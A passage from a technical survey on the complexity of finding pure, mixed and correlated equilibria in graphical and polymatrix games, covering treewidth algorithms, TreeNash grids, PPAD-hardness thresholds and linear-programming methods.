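For a fixed treewidth, the running time above is polynomial, but its degree grows with the treewidth. In 2015 Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen published an algorithm that seemed to remove this problem, with a claimed running time of $m^w$ times a fixed power of the size of the game. Lampis and Lu (2026) show in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* that the algorithm is wrong and that probably no algorithm can achieve this running time.

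The error concerns what the algorithm stores. When it finishes with a player, it keeps the other players' best responses to that player's action and discards the action itself. But a best response may also depend on neighbours that the algorithm has not reached yet. Lampis and Lu give a counterexample with four players, each with two actions:

- Players 1 and 4 are indifferent between their actions.
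- If players 1 and 4 match, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 2.
- If players 1 and 4 differ, player 2 wants to differ from player 3, and player 3 wants to match player 2.

In both cases one of players 2 and 3 wants to match and the other wants to differ, so there is no pure equilibrium. The bags {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} give the graph treewidth 2. When the algorithm finishes with player 1, it cannot rule out any combination of actions for players 2 and 3, because player 4's action is not yet fixed. When it reaches player 4, it has already discarded player 1's action, so it wrongly reports an equilibrium.

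#### Why a repair is unlikely

Lampis and Lu prove a more general result by turning a version of the clique problem into a game. The points of a graph come in $q$ groups, and the task is to choose one point from each group so that all the chosen points are joined to one another. The game has three kinds of players, all with two actions:

1. Each group has a set of selectors, whose actions spell out the number of a point in binary. A group of 1,024 points needs ten selectors, who are indifferent between their actions.
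2. Each pair of groups has a checker, who prefers action 1 exactly when the two chosen points are joined.
3. Each checker has two further players, who play matching pennies unless the checker chooses 1.

A pure equilibrium exists exactly when every checker can choose 1, which means that the selectors have found a clique.

With five groups of 1,024 points, the game has 50 selectors, ten checkers and 20 matching-pennies players. Every edge of its graph has a checker or a matching-pennies player at one end, and there are only 30 of these players, so the treewidth is at most 30. With a million points in each group, the game would need twice as many selectors, but still only 30 other players.

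An algorithm with the running time that Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed would therefore make the clique problem fixed-parameter tractable. The checkers' tables grow only polynomially with the size of the groups. A checker's neighbours are 20 selectors and two matching-pennies players, so its table has $2^{23}$ entries, eight for each pair of points.

The 2015 paper also claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for all graphical games with two actions per player. Schoenebeck and Vadhan had already proved that problem NP-complete, so this claim would imply that P equals NP.

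### Storing fewer neighbours

The dependence on treewidth is unavoidable, but Lampis and Lu found that the standard algorithm stores more than it needs. Let $d$ be the largest number of other players who affect any one player, so $d = k - 1$. For each player in a bag, the standard algorithm stores the actions of that player and of the up to $d$ others who affect that player, which gives a running time of about $m^{(d+1)w}$.

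The improvement is easiest to see when the bags form a line instead of a tree. The smallest width of such an arrangement is the pathwidth, which is at least as large as the treewidth. At each point along the line, the algorithm has passed some of a player's neighbours and has yet to reach the others, and it needs to store actions only for the smaller of these two sets. At first it stores the actions of the few neighbours it has passed, and later it tries out possible actions for the few still to come. When it switches from one set to the other, it looks at the whole neighbourhood once and checks whether the player's action is a best response.

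On a line, the smaller set contains at most half of the neighbours. In a tree, three branches can meet at one bag with a third of the neighbours in each, so the method can leave out only about one third. The exponents become

$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{d}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor \times \text{pathwidth} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left\lfloor \tfrac{2d}{3} + 1 \right\rfloor \times \text{treewidth},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table gives the number that multiplies the width.

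| Others who affect a player ($d$) | Standard algorithm | New, treewidth | New, pathwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

With two actions per player, $d = 3$ and a pathwidth of 10, the main factor falls from $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) to $2^{20}$ (about a million).

A third algorithm uses cutwidth. For any ordering of the players in a line, we can count the arrows that cross each gap between adjacent players, with a two-way influence counting as two. The cutwidth is the largest of these counts in the ordering that makes this largest count as small as possible. The running time is about $m$ to the power of the cutwidth, with no separate factor for $d$. But a player with many neighbours has many of them on one side in any ordering, so large neighbourhoods also make the cutwidth large.

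Lampis and Lu give strong evidence that the pathwidth and cutwidth algorithms are the best possible. For logical formulas of pathwidth $p$, the standard test for a solution takes about $2^p$ time, and the pw-SETH conjecture is that no algorithm can lower the base 2. They prove that the base $m$ in their cutwidth algorithm can be lowered if and only if this conjecture is false. The same holds for pathwidth when $d$ is odd and at least 3, but a gap remains for even $d$.

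There is also a gap for treewidth. With $d = 3$, the algorithm's exponent is $3w$, while the lower bound carried over from pathwidth is only $2w$. Lampis and Lu construct graphs for which joining all players with a common neighbourhood raises the treewidth by about the factor in their theorem. A faster algorithm would therefore need more than a better way of arranging the bags. Few known problems are harder for treewidth than for pathwidth, but Lampis and Lu suspect that this is one of them.

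### Avoiding only the worst action

Ahunbay and colleagues relax the pure equilibrium condition, requiring only that no player plays a worst response, an action strictly worse for that player than every alternative. With two actions, this is the same as requiring best responses. With more actions, it is a much weaker requirement, but deciding whether such a profile exists is still NP-complete for circuit games with any fixed number of actions.

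The two problems separate in graphical games where players have many actions and few neighbours. Ahunbay and colleagues consider games in which every player has $m$ actions and at most $d$ neighbours, with

$$m \ge e\,(d^2 + 1), \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

In this class, a player can have three neighbours only when there are at least 28 actions. With 27 or fewer, the graphs consist only of lines, rings and isolated players, so pure equilibria are easy to find. With 28 or more, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. However, there is always a profile in which no player plays a worst response, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time if it can identify worst responses efficiently.

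The existence proof chooses every player's action at random, so each player has a chance of at most $1/m$ of playing a worst response. Whether one player does so is independent of whether players more than two steps away in the graph do, so each of these events depends on at most $d^2$ others. The Lovász local lemma, a theorem of probability, states that when rare events have so few dependencies, it is possible for none of them to occur. Some choice of actions therefore has no player playing a worst response. The proof does not use treewidth.

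The hardness proof for pure equilibria takes a game with at most three actions per player and adds copies of the actions until every player has enough actions. Copying preserves the difficulty of finding a best response. But if every action has a copy, no action is strictly worse than all the others, so every profile avoids worst responses. The contrast between finding best responses and avoiding worst ones is therefore extreme in these games, although the existence theorem also covers games without copies.

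### When the payoffs are sums

In a graphical game, the list of combinations in which a player's action is a best response is never longer than the player's local table. Other representations don't have this property. Gottlob and colleagues give an example in which a short program computes the payoffs. One player's payoff depends on whether the others' actions satisfy a logical formula. If they don't, this player and a partner play matching pennies. Deciding whether this game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even though its graph is a tree.

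Sums of two-player games are less flexible than logical formulas, but they can cause the same problem. Consider the task of choosing some numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to a target $T$, which is NP-hard. Give each number a player, who chooses whether to include it and is indifferent. A central player compares the total with $T$ and answers "equal", "more" or "less". With either of the last two answers, it must also show heads or tails. Its payoffs are:

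- 0 for "equal"
- twice the total minus $T$ for "more"
- twice $T$ minus the total for "less"

Here "twice" applies to the whole difference. The central player also loses 1 if it shows a coin that doesn't match that of a partner, who wants the coins to differ. If the total is $T$, "equal" is a best response and the game is at a pure equilibrium. Otherwise, the central player gives the correct answer with a matching coin, but the partner then switches, so there is no pure equilibrium. Each number adds its own amount to the payoffs, so this is a polymatrix game on a star. With 40 numbers, it has 820 payoff entries, but the central player's neighbourhood has about 11 trillion combinations of actions.

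The difficulty comes from large numbers. If all 40 numbers are at most 1,000, there are at most 40,001 possible totals. A program can then add the players one at a time and record which totals the players so far can reach.

With hyperedges of three players, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can be hard even when the payoffs are small numbers. As in the earlier maximum cut example, some players can represent the vertices of a graph, and the central player can earn one unit for each edge whose two ends choose different actions. If the total falls short of a target, the central player prefers to play matching pennies with the partner, so a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the graph has a cut that reaches the target. Only the central player depends on many others, so the graph of who affects whom is still a star. But a player who represents a vertex can appear in several of the central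 player's tables, so a program cannot simply add up the players' effects one at a time.

Gottlob and colleagues give a condition that rules out all these examples. If the number of neighbours is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log(\text{size of the description})}{\log m},$$

the lists of best responses stay polynomial in length, whatever form the payoffs take. Together with bounded treewidth or hypertree width, this makes pure equilibria easy to find in polymatrix and hypergraphical games too. For a description with a million entries and two actions per player, the fraction is about 20.

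## Mixed equilibria: where sparse structure helps and where it does not

By Nash's theorem, a game always has a mixed equilibrium, even when it has no pure one, so the difficulty lies in finding it. A program cannot list all of a player's mixed strategies as it can list the actions, because a probability can take infinitely many values. TreeNash, the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues published with the definition of graphical games, restricts the probabilities to a grid. It then works through a tree of players much as the search for pure equilibria worked along a line of them.

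### TreeNash on a small tree

Suppose B has three neighbours, A, C and D, who are not neighbours of one another, and all four play the public good game with ladders. Having the use of a ladder is worth 1 and buying one costs 0.4. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the probabilities that the players buy. An outer player such as A gains $1 - b - 0.4 = 0.6 - b$ from buying instead of going without, and B gains

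$$(1-a)(1-c)(1-d) - 0.4.$$

We allow only multiples of 0.1 as probabilities and choose D as the root of the tree. The algorithm goes from the leaves, A and C, through B to D, and then back.

1. For A, it lists the pairs $(b, a)$ in which $a$ is a best response to $b$. A buys for certain if $b$ is below 0.6, never buys if $b$ is above 0.6, and can use any probability if $b$ is exactly 0.6. The list for C is the same.
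2. For B, it lists the pairs $(d, b)$ for which suitable values of $a$ and $c$ exist. Both must be on the leaves' lists for this $b$, and $b$ must be a best response to $a$, $c$ and $d$. It stores the values of $a$ and $c$ that work, which Kearns and colleagues call a witness.
3. For D, it keeps each value of $d$ that is a best response to some $b$ paired with it on B's list.
4. It picks one of these values and reads the witnesses back towards the leaves.

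Step 2 produces this list:

| $b$ | Values of $d$ on the list | Witness $(a, c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | (1, 1) |
| 0.6 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | depends on $d$; for 0.2, (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5) |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 to 0.6 | (0, 0) |

There is no row for $b = 0.3$, for example, because A and C would then buy for certain and B would have no reason to buy. In step 3, $b = 0$ requires $d = 1$, and $b = 1$ requires $d = 0$. If $b = 0.6$, D is indifferent and can use any value in that row. The rows for $b = 0.7$ to $0.9$ are ruled out because D would not buy, and those rows do not list $d = 0$. If we pick $d = 0.2$, then $b$ must be 0.6, and one witness is $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0$. B's gain from buying is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.8 - 0.4 = 0$, so everyone is indifferent and this is an equilibrium.

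The ladder price in this example puts the outer players' point of indifference on the grid. At a price of 0.45, they would be indifferent only at $b = 0.55$, which is not on the grid, and the lists would omit the equilibria in which they mix. In a game without pure equilibria, the lists could be empty. The algorithm therefore accepts any strategy within $\epsilon$ of a best response. If the grid is fine enough, the grid point nearest to each exact equilibrium passes this test, so the lists contain an approximation of every equilibrium.

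In this example, B's step goes through $11^4$ = 14,641 combinations, as many as a search of the whole game would, because B's neighbourhood includes every player. In a tree of a hundred players with at most three neighbours each, the algorithm goes through fewer than 1.5 million combinations, while the whole game has $11^{100}$.

Because the lists cover all equilibria, the algorithm can also choose among them. With some extra bookkeeping, it finds an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium that approximately maximises the total payoff, or the payoff of the worst-off player. Finding an exact equilibrium with either property is NP-hard even in two-player games. For graphs that are nearly trees, Kearns and colleagues merge players into groups until a tree remains, but the running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

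### How fine the grid must be

For games with two actions per player, Kearns and colleagues prove that it is enough for the distance between grid points to be at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2^{k+2}\, k \log_2 k},$$

provided it also meets a much weaker second condition. A player's expected payoff is a sum of $2^k$ terms. They bound the rounding error in each term and add up the bounds, which is why the number of steps grows exponentially with the neighbourhood.

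Ortiz shows that a linear number of steps is enough. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and every player has $m$ actions and at most $d$ neighbours, the grid needs only

$$\left\lceil \frac{2\,m\,d}{\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

steps. The table compares the two bounds for two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Neighbours of each player | Steps, Kearns and colleagues | Steps, Ortiz |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,120 | 120 |
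| 7 | 245,760 | 280 |
| 15 | 167,772,160 | 600 |

The growth can be linear because the errors from rounding each neighbour's probability add up. With two actions, a player's expected payoff is linear in each neighbour's probability, so changing one of these probabilities by $\delta$ changes the payoff by at most $\delta$, and changing all $d$ in turn changes it by at most $d\delta$. Rounding an exact equilibrium can therefore raise the payoff from the best deviation by up to $d\delta$ and lower the player's own payoff by up to $d\delta$, plus another $\delta$ for rounding the player's own probability. The result is a $(2d+1)\delta$-Nash equilibrium. On a grid with $s$ steps, $\delta$ is at most $1/(2s)$, so 35 steps are enough for three neighbours and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Ortiz's formula covers any number of actions and gives somewhat more steps than necessary when there are only two.

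The difference matters because the algorithm tries every combination of grid points in a neighbourhood. With three neighbours, there are about 214 million combinations on Ortiz's grid and about $7 \times 10^{14}$ on the original one. Kearns and colleagues describe their running time as polynomial in the size of the game, but this is true only if $k$ stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise the time grows roughly like $2^{k^2}$, while a local table has only $2^k$ entries. On Ortiz's grid the time grows like $k^k$, which is the size of the table raised to the power $\log_2 k$ and so still grows slightly faster than polynomially.

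The same grid also works on graphs that are not trees. Each player's list of acceptable combinations is a constraint, as in the search for pure equilibria, so the methods for bounded treewidth and hypertree width apply. If the number of actions and the size of the neighbourhoods are also bounded, Ortiz obtains a fully polynomial approximation scheme.

### Many small tables

Ortiz proves his bound for all multi-hypermatrix games, in which each player $j$ adds up payoffs from a private list $\mathcal{C}_j$ of hyperedges. Let $R_{j,C}$ be the difference between the largest and smallest entries in $j$'s table for hyperedge $C$. Player $i$'s grid then needs

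$$\left\lceil \frac{2\,m}{\epsilon}\; \max_{j}\, \sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}_j} R_{j,C}\,(|C|-1) \right\rceil$$

steps, where $j$ runs over the players whom $i$ affects. (For very large $\epsilon$ the theorem does not apply.) Every hyperedge on a player's list adds the range of its table, multiplied by the number of other members. If the tables all have entries from 0 to 1, doubling the number of hyperedges doubles the number of steps.

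The ranges often shrink as the number of hyperedges grows. In a polymatrix game where the ranges of each player's tables add up to 1, the bound for two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 40 steps, however many neighbours a player has. The formula gives a much finer grid when large entries in different tables cancel. In the earlier example with entries such as 21 and −20, player 1's total payoff always lies between 0 and 1, but the ranges of the three tables are 41, 20.2 and 20.2, so the formula gives 3,256 steps for the three other players. If we split the same payoff into three identical tables with a range of 1/3 each, the formula gives 40 steps.

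The other obstacle, the number of combinations, remains even with a coarse grid. In a polymatrix game where a central player has 100 neighbours, who have no other neighbours, and every player has two actions, the central player's tables have only 400 entries. But TreeNash would try every combination of the neighbours' strategies, and with 41 grid points per neighbour there are more than $10^{161}$ combinations.

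Ortiz and Irfan (2017), in *Tractable Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Generalized Graphical Games*, avoid this by rounding payoffs as well as probabilities. The neighbours affect the central player's best response only through two totals, its expected payoffs from its two actions. For each mixed strategy of the central player, the algorithm adds the neighbours one at a time and records which pairs of rounded totals those added so far can produce while playing approximate best responses. After the last neighbour, it checks whether the central player's strategy is nearly a best response to one of these pairs. The same technique is used to search for a set of numbers with a given sum.

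Each rounding adds a small error, so the steps between payoffs must shrink as the number of neighbours grows. Ortiz and Irfan use $4/\epsilon$ steps per hyperedge, which for 100 neighbours and $\epsilon = 0.1$ makes 4,000 steps and about 16 million pairs of totals. That is a lot of pairs, but the number grows only with the square of the number of neighbours. On a tree polymatrix game the whole algorithm takes time

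$$n \left(\frac{mk}{\epsilon}\right)^{O(m)},$$

so for a fixed number of actions it is a fully polynomial approximation scheme. A more elaborate version, which also rounds partway through each expected payoff, does the same for tree graphical games with joint tables.

The restriction on actions is unavoidable. Any two-player game is a tree with a single edge, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved that two-player games with an unlimited number of actions have no fully polynomial scheme unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. The scheme also requires the local tables to have bounded ranges. Ortiz and Irfan point out that this is milder than the common assumption that all entries lie between 0 and 1.

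### Exact equilibria

TreeNash also has an exact version, which replaces the grid with a description of all the pairs that work. In the ladder example, the pairs $(b, a)$ for A form three line segments, one where A buys, one where A does not buy and one where A is indifferent. The pairs $(d, b)$ for B form four segments. Kearns and colleagues prove that the pairs always form a finite number of rectangles, some of which may be as thin as a line or a point. However, the number of rectangles can grow exponentially with the number of players.

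In the same paper they announced a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a single exact equilibrium on a tree, and Littman, Kearns and Singh published it shortly afterwards. In 2006, Edith Elkind, Leslie Ann Goldberg and Paul Goldberg showed that the algorithm's output is not always an equilibrium. They gave a correct algorithm for games with two actions per player, which runs in polynomial time if no player has more than two neighbours, meaning the graph consists of paths and cycles. On a path, each new player adds at most two new endpoints to the intervals that describe the rectangles, so the description stays short.

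Where a tree branches, the rectangles from different branches can combine. Elkind and her co-authors constructed trees of pathwidth 2 and bounded degree on which any algorithm of this kind takes exponential time, though a different kind of algorithm might still be fast on the same trees. They also proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two-action games with at most three neighbours per player and some constant pathwidth. The graphs in this second result contain cycles, and their pathwidth need not be 2.

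Bounded pathwidth implies bounded treewidth, so Ortiz's approximation scheme works on the same graphs for which the exact problem is hard. The contrast is even sharper for polymatrix games. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved in 2020 that finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game on a tree is PPAD-hard with only twenty actions per player. Ortiz and Irfan's scheme covers these games too, because the number of actions is constant.

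The results are consistent because the scheme's running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, and an exact equilibrium may require an error that is exponentially small in the size of the game. With an error of $2^{-100}$, for example, $1/\epsilon$ is about $10^{30}$. With twenty actions, the scheme is impractical even at $\epsilon = 0.1$. For three neighbours, the base $mk/\epsilon$ is then 800, and even if the exponent were only $m$, the running time would be around $10^{58}$.

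#### The best equilibrium may be impossible to write down

Every two-action graphical game on a bounded-degree tree with rational payoffs has an equilibrium in rational probabilities. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, show that this can fail for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Their example has three players, U, V and W, in a line. U is always indifferent, and W wants to differ from V, so V must play each action with probability 1/2. If U plays action 1 with probability $u$, V is indifferent only if W plays action 1 with probability $(u+1)/(u+2)$. The game has one equilibrium for each $u$, with total payoff

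$$\frac{(3-u)(u+1)}{u+2} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The maximum is at $u = \sqrt{5} - 2$, which is irrational even though all the payoffs are integers. On longer paths, the best equilibrium can require any algebraic number between 0 and 1 as a probability.

Elkind and colleagues therefore look for an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible. This is often preferable to an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium with a high total payoff, because that total may be higher than any exact equilibrium can achieve. Their algorithm works on bounded-degree trees if there are few enough rectangles, and its running time also grows with the largest payoff.

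### When even a fixed error is hard to reach

On general sparse graphs, allowing a larger $\epsilon$ does not make equilibria much easier to find. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that, for some constant $\epsilon$, finding an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. Such a game has at most 12 payoff entries per player, so the difficulty cannot come from large tables or large neighbourhoods. The constant in such results was tiny at first. Ortiz and Irfan quote a version with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and 10,000 actions.

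Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos raised it greatly with a problem called Pure-Circuit. A circuit consists of variables with the values 0, 1 and "undetermined", connected by logical gates that may form loops. Every circuit has a solution, but finding one is PPAD-complete. To turn a circuit into a game, one replaces each variable with a player whose probability of playing action 1 represents the variable's value. For a "not" gate, the output player earns a point for choosing a different action from the input player.

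The crucial gate is called PURIFY. It has one input and two outputs, and at least one output must be 0 or 1 even if the input is undetermined. Suppose the input player plays 1 with probability $x$, and let the two output players' gains from playing 1 be

$$x - \tfrac{1}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If $x$ is at most 1/2, the player with the higher threshold would lose at least 1/6 by playing 1. If $x$ is at least 1/2, the player with the lower threshold would gain at least 1/6 by playing 1. In a well-supported equilibrium, every action that a player uses earns within $\epsilon$ of the best, so for any $\epsilon$ below 1/6, at least one output player must play a single action with certainty. Errors therefore don't build up from gate to gate, which is why the problem stays hard for a fixed $\epsilon$. More careful constructions tolerate larger errors.

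#### The best constants so far

These are the best known constants for games with two actions per player, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

| Game and equilibrium | PPAD-hard for every constant error below | Polynomial-time algorithm for error |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical, $\epsilon$-Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polymatrix, well-supported | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Polymatrix, $\epsilon$-Nash | about 0.088 | 0.191 |

In a graphical game with two actions per player, the trivial algorithm has everyone play each action with probability 1/2. The better action earns at most 1 more than the worse one, so a player can gain at most 0.5 by switching to it. Deligkas and his co-authors proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can lower this error by any constant unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Polymatrix games are easier to approximate because their payoffs split into pairwise terms. An error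 of 0.191 is achievable in polynomial time, although small errors are still not easy to achieve. For games in which each player has at most three neighbours, *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) shows that approximation is hard for every constant error below 1/12, or about 0.083.

The 0.191 comes from *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) and improves an earlier 0.2. In outline, the algorithm starts with everyone undecided. It looks for an undecided player who prefers the same action whatever probabilities between $p$ and $1-p$ the other undecided players use. It then fixes that player's probability of the preferred action at $1-p$, and repeats until no such player is left. Each decision narrows the possibilities for the others, so no earlier decision has to change. Players still undecided at the end play each action with probability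 1/2.

A player with a fixed strategy uses the worse action with probability $p$ and so loses at most $p$. For an undecided player, let $g$ be the size of the payoff gap between the two actions when all undecided players use probability 1/2. Let $r$ be the furthest the gap can move in either direction if they may use any probability. The payoff scale implies $g + r \le 1$. Because the player's preference can still go either way when the others stay between $p$ and $1-p$, we also have $g \le (1-2p)\,r$. Together these give

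$$g \le \frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)},$$

and a player who mixes evenly loses half of $g$. Both kinds of loss are equal at $p = (3 - \sqrt{5})/4$, or about 0.191.

Generalised circuits are an older tool for hardness proofs. Their variables take values between 0 and 1, and their gates add, subtract or compare these values with an error of at most $\epsilon$. Earlier results had left the complexity of solving such a circuit open for $\epsilon$ between 1/10 and 1/2. The main result of Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos is that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant $\epsilon$ below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for every constant from 1/6 upwards. A hardness proof that starts from generalised circuits therefore cannot start with an error of 1/6 or more. A stronger hardness result has to use Pure-Circuit or special features of the game.

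#### Letting some players be far from equilibrium

One can relax the problem further by letting a fraction $\delta$ of the players respond as badly as they like. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem stays PPAD-hard for some positive constants $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. This is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, named after a theorem about approximate solutions to problems in NP. The original statement concerns generalised circuits, but *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) notes that it is equivalent to hardness for polymatrix games. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof generated with one of its models. The proof concerns the original formulation, which requires a quasilinear reduction (one that makes a problem only slightly longer), as *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains. That paper still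 treats the conjecture as an assumption.

The fraction $\delta$ cannot be very large on the sparsest graphs. For polymatrix games with a fixed number of actions in which at most two others affect each player, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm that leaves at most about a quarter of the players not playing a best response. The algorithm sets aside up to a quarter of the players so that the rest fall into small groups with no cycle of influence between them. It then solves the groups one at a time in the order of the arrows, as with the regulator and the firms.

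### Hardness that spreads to other games

Sparse polymatrix games have become a standard starting point for proving that other games are hard. A comparison with two-player games shows why they are so useful. In a two-player game with $N$ actions each, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that some $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium uses only on the order of $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ actions per player. One can find it by trying all small sets of actions, in time

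$$N^{O((\log N)/\epsilon^2)}.$$

For a constant $\epsilon$, this is only slightly more than polynomial. A constant error is therefore probably much easier to reach in a two-player game with a huge table than in a many-player game with tiny tables. Ortiz notes that searching small sets of actions suits games with many actions, while a grid suits games with few actions and a small $\epsilon$.

Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proves that the method of Lipton and his co-authors is essentially the best possible when $\epsilon$ shrinks slowly as $N$ grows. Earlier arguments had not ruled out a running time with $1/\epsilon$ in the exponent instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. His proof starts from polymatrix games in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, and it assumes that finding an approximate equilibrium for most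 of the players takes time nearly exponential in the number of players. This assumption follows from the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and ETH for PPAD, the assumption that some problems in PPAD require exponential time.

A concrete constant can be useful in economics, as in the study of network Cournot competition. In this game, firms choose how much to supply to several markets, and each market's price falls as its total supply rises. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) studies polynomial price functions with convex quadratic costs. If the polynomials have degree three or less, an equilibrium is easy to approximate to high precision for any number of firms. With degree four, this stays easy for up to three firms per market, and with degree five, for up to two. Beyond these limits, it is PPAD-hard to approximate an equilibrium even to within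 a fixed error.

For the hard cases, the proof turns each player of a sparse polymatrix game into a firm whose deliveries to two private markets represent the player's probabilities. A sufficiently accurate equilibrium of the economy then yields a 0.05-Nash equilibrium of the polymatrix game. The proof works because the polymatrix problem is hard for every constant error below 1/12. Rubinstein's original result alone would not have allowed an error as large as 0.05.

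### Zero-sum polymatrix games

Zero-sum polymatrix games are an important exception to this hardness. If all players' payoffs add up to zero in every profile, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time, whatever the graph and however many actions the players have. Cai, Candogan and their co-authors proved this in 2016, generalising von Neumann's minimax theorem for two players.

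The linear program has the players' mixed strategies $x_q$ as unknowns and one further number $w_p$ for each player. It minimises $\sum_p w_p$ subject to

$$w_p \;\ge\; \sum_{q \neq p} \sum_{b} u_{pq}(a, b)\, x_q(b) \qquad \text{for every player } p \text{ and action } a.$$

The right side is $p$'s expected payoff from action $a$, so $w_p$ is at least the best payoff $p$ could get against the others' strategies, and therefore at least $p$'s actual payoff $u_p(x)$. Since the actual payoffs add up to zero, the sum of the $w_p$ cannot be negative. In a Nash equilibrium, each player already earns the best possible payoff, so the sum can be zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero, every $w_p$ must equal $u_p(x)$, and no player can gain by deviating. The solutions of the program are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

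For twenty players with two actions each, the program has 60 unknowns and 40 of these inequalities. The pairwise structure is essential because it keeps the right side linear in the probabilities. The exception does not extend to hyperedges of three players. We can make any two-player game zero-sum by adding a third player who has no influence on the others and whose payoff is the negative of their total. Finding an equilibrium is still as hard as in the original game. The third player's payoff depends on the first two players' actions jointly, so it does not fit a polymatrix game.

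The individual two-player games need not be zero-sum, as long as all the players' payoffs sum to zero. Cai et al. show, however, that every such game is equivalent to one in which each pair's payoffs add up to a constant. Unlike in two-player zero-sum games, a player need not get the same payoff in every equilibrium, so the game may have no single value for each player. Suppose player 3 must hand one unit to either player 1 or player 2 and does not care which. Every choice by player 3 is an equilibrium, and player 1's payoff can be anything from 0 to 1.

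This exception does not extend even to two-team games, in which players on the same team share the gains from every game they play with each other, while every game between opponents is zero-sum. Teammates' gains do not cancel, so the total payoff varies with the strategies and contains products of probabilities, and the argument for the linear program fails. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan proved in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2025) that finding an equilibrium of a two-team polymatrix game is CLS-hard. CLS is a class inside PPAD that contains the problem of following a slope downhill until it levels out, as gradient descent does. Researchers believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

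Also in 2025, Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan showed that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete even with three players, when two teammates face a single adversary and all payoffs are sums of two-player games. This hardness concerns high precision. Against a single adversary, gradient methods find an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, which is not expected to be possible for sparse polymatrix games in general. Cai and Daskalakis had already shown in 2011 that the problem is PPAD-complete with three teams.

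## Correlated equilibria

Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a sparse polymatrix game is PPAD-hard. If an intermediary may coordinate the players, however, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an exact correlated equilibrium of every such game. This is surprising at first because the linear program for correlated equilibria has one unknown for each action profile. For twenty players with two actions each, it has 1,048,576 unknowns and 40 incentive conditions, one for each player and each switch between actions. With a hundred players, a computer could not even store all the probabilities.

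The answer itself can be much shorter. A linear program with few conditions has a solution in which few unknowns differ from zero. If player $p$ has $m_p$ actions, some correlated equilibrium uses at most

$$1 + \sum_p m_p (m_p - 1)$$

profiles, or 41 for the twenty players. The difficulty is to find a suitable 41 among more than a million.

### The ellipsoid method "against hope"

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden work with the dual of the linear program, which swaps unknowns and conditions. For twenty players it has 40 unknowns and 1,048,576 conditions. Each unknown $y^p_{ij} \ge 0$ can be read as the rate at which player $p$ switches from action $i$ to action $j$. In every profile $s$, the gains from switching, weighted by these rates, must add up to at least 1:

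$$\sum_p \sum_j y^p_{s_p j}\,\left[u_p(j, s_{-p}) - u_p(s)\right] \ge 1.$$

By the duality theorem of linear programming, a game has a correlated equilibrium exactly when no rates satisfy all these conditions.

Matching pennies has four profiles. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. Let $a$ and $b$ be player 1's rates of switching from heads to tails and from tails to heads, and let $c$ and $d$ be the corresponding rates for player 2.

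| Profile | Condition |
|---|---|
| heads, heads | $c - a \ge 1$ |
| heads, tails | $a - d \ge 1$ |
| tails, heads | $b - c \ge 1$ |
| tails, tails | $d - b \ge 1$ |

Adding the four conditions gives $0 \ge 4$, so no rates satisfy them all. The weights in this sum also give a correlated equilibrium of the game. Each condition has the same weight, so each profile has probability 1/4.

A large game has too many conditions to add up directly, but a Markov chain shows that every proposed list of rates fails. Suppose each player keeps switching actions at the proposed rates, independently of the others, until the probabilities stop changing. Each player then switches into each action as often as out of it. With the other players' actions held fixed, each switch into an action adds that action's payoff to the total gain, and each switch out subtracts it. These cancel, so the average gain is zero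 and the gain cannot be at least 1 in every profile.

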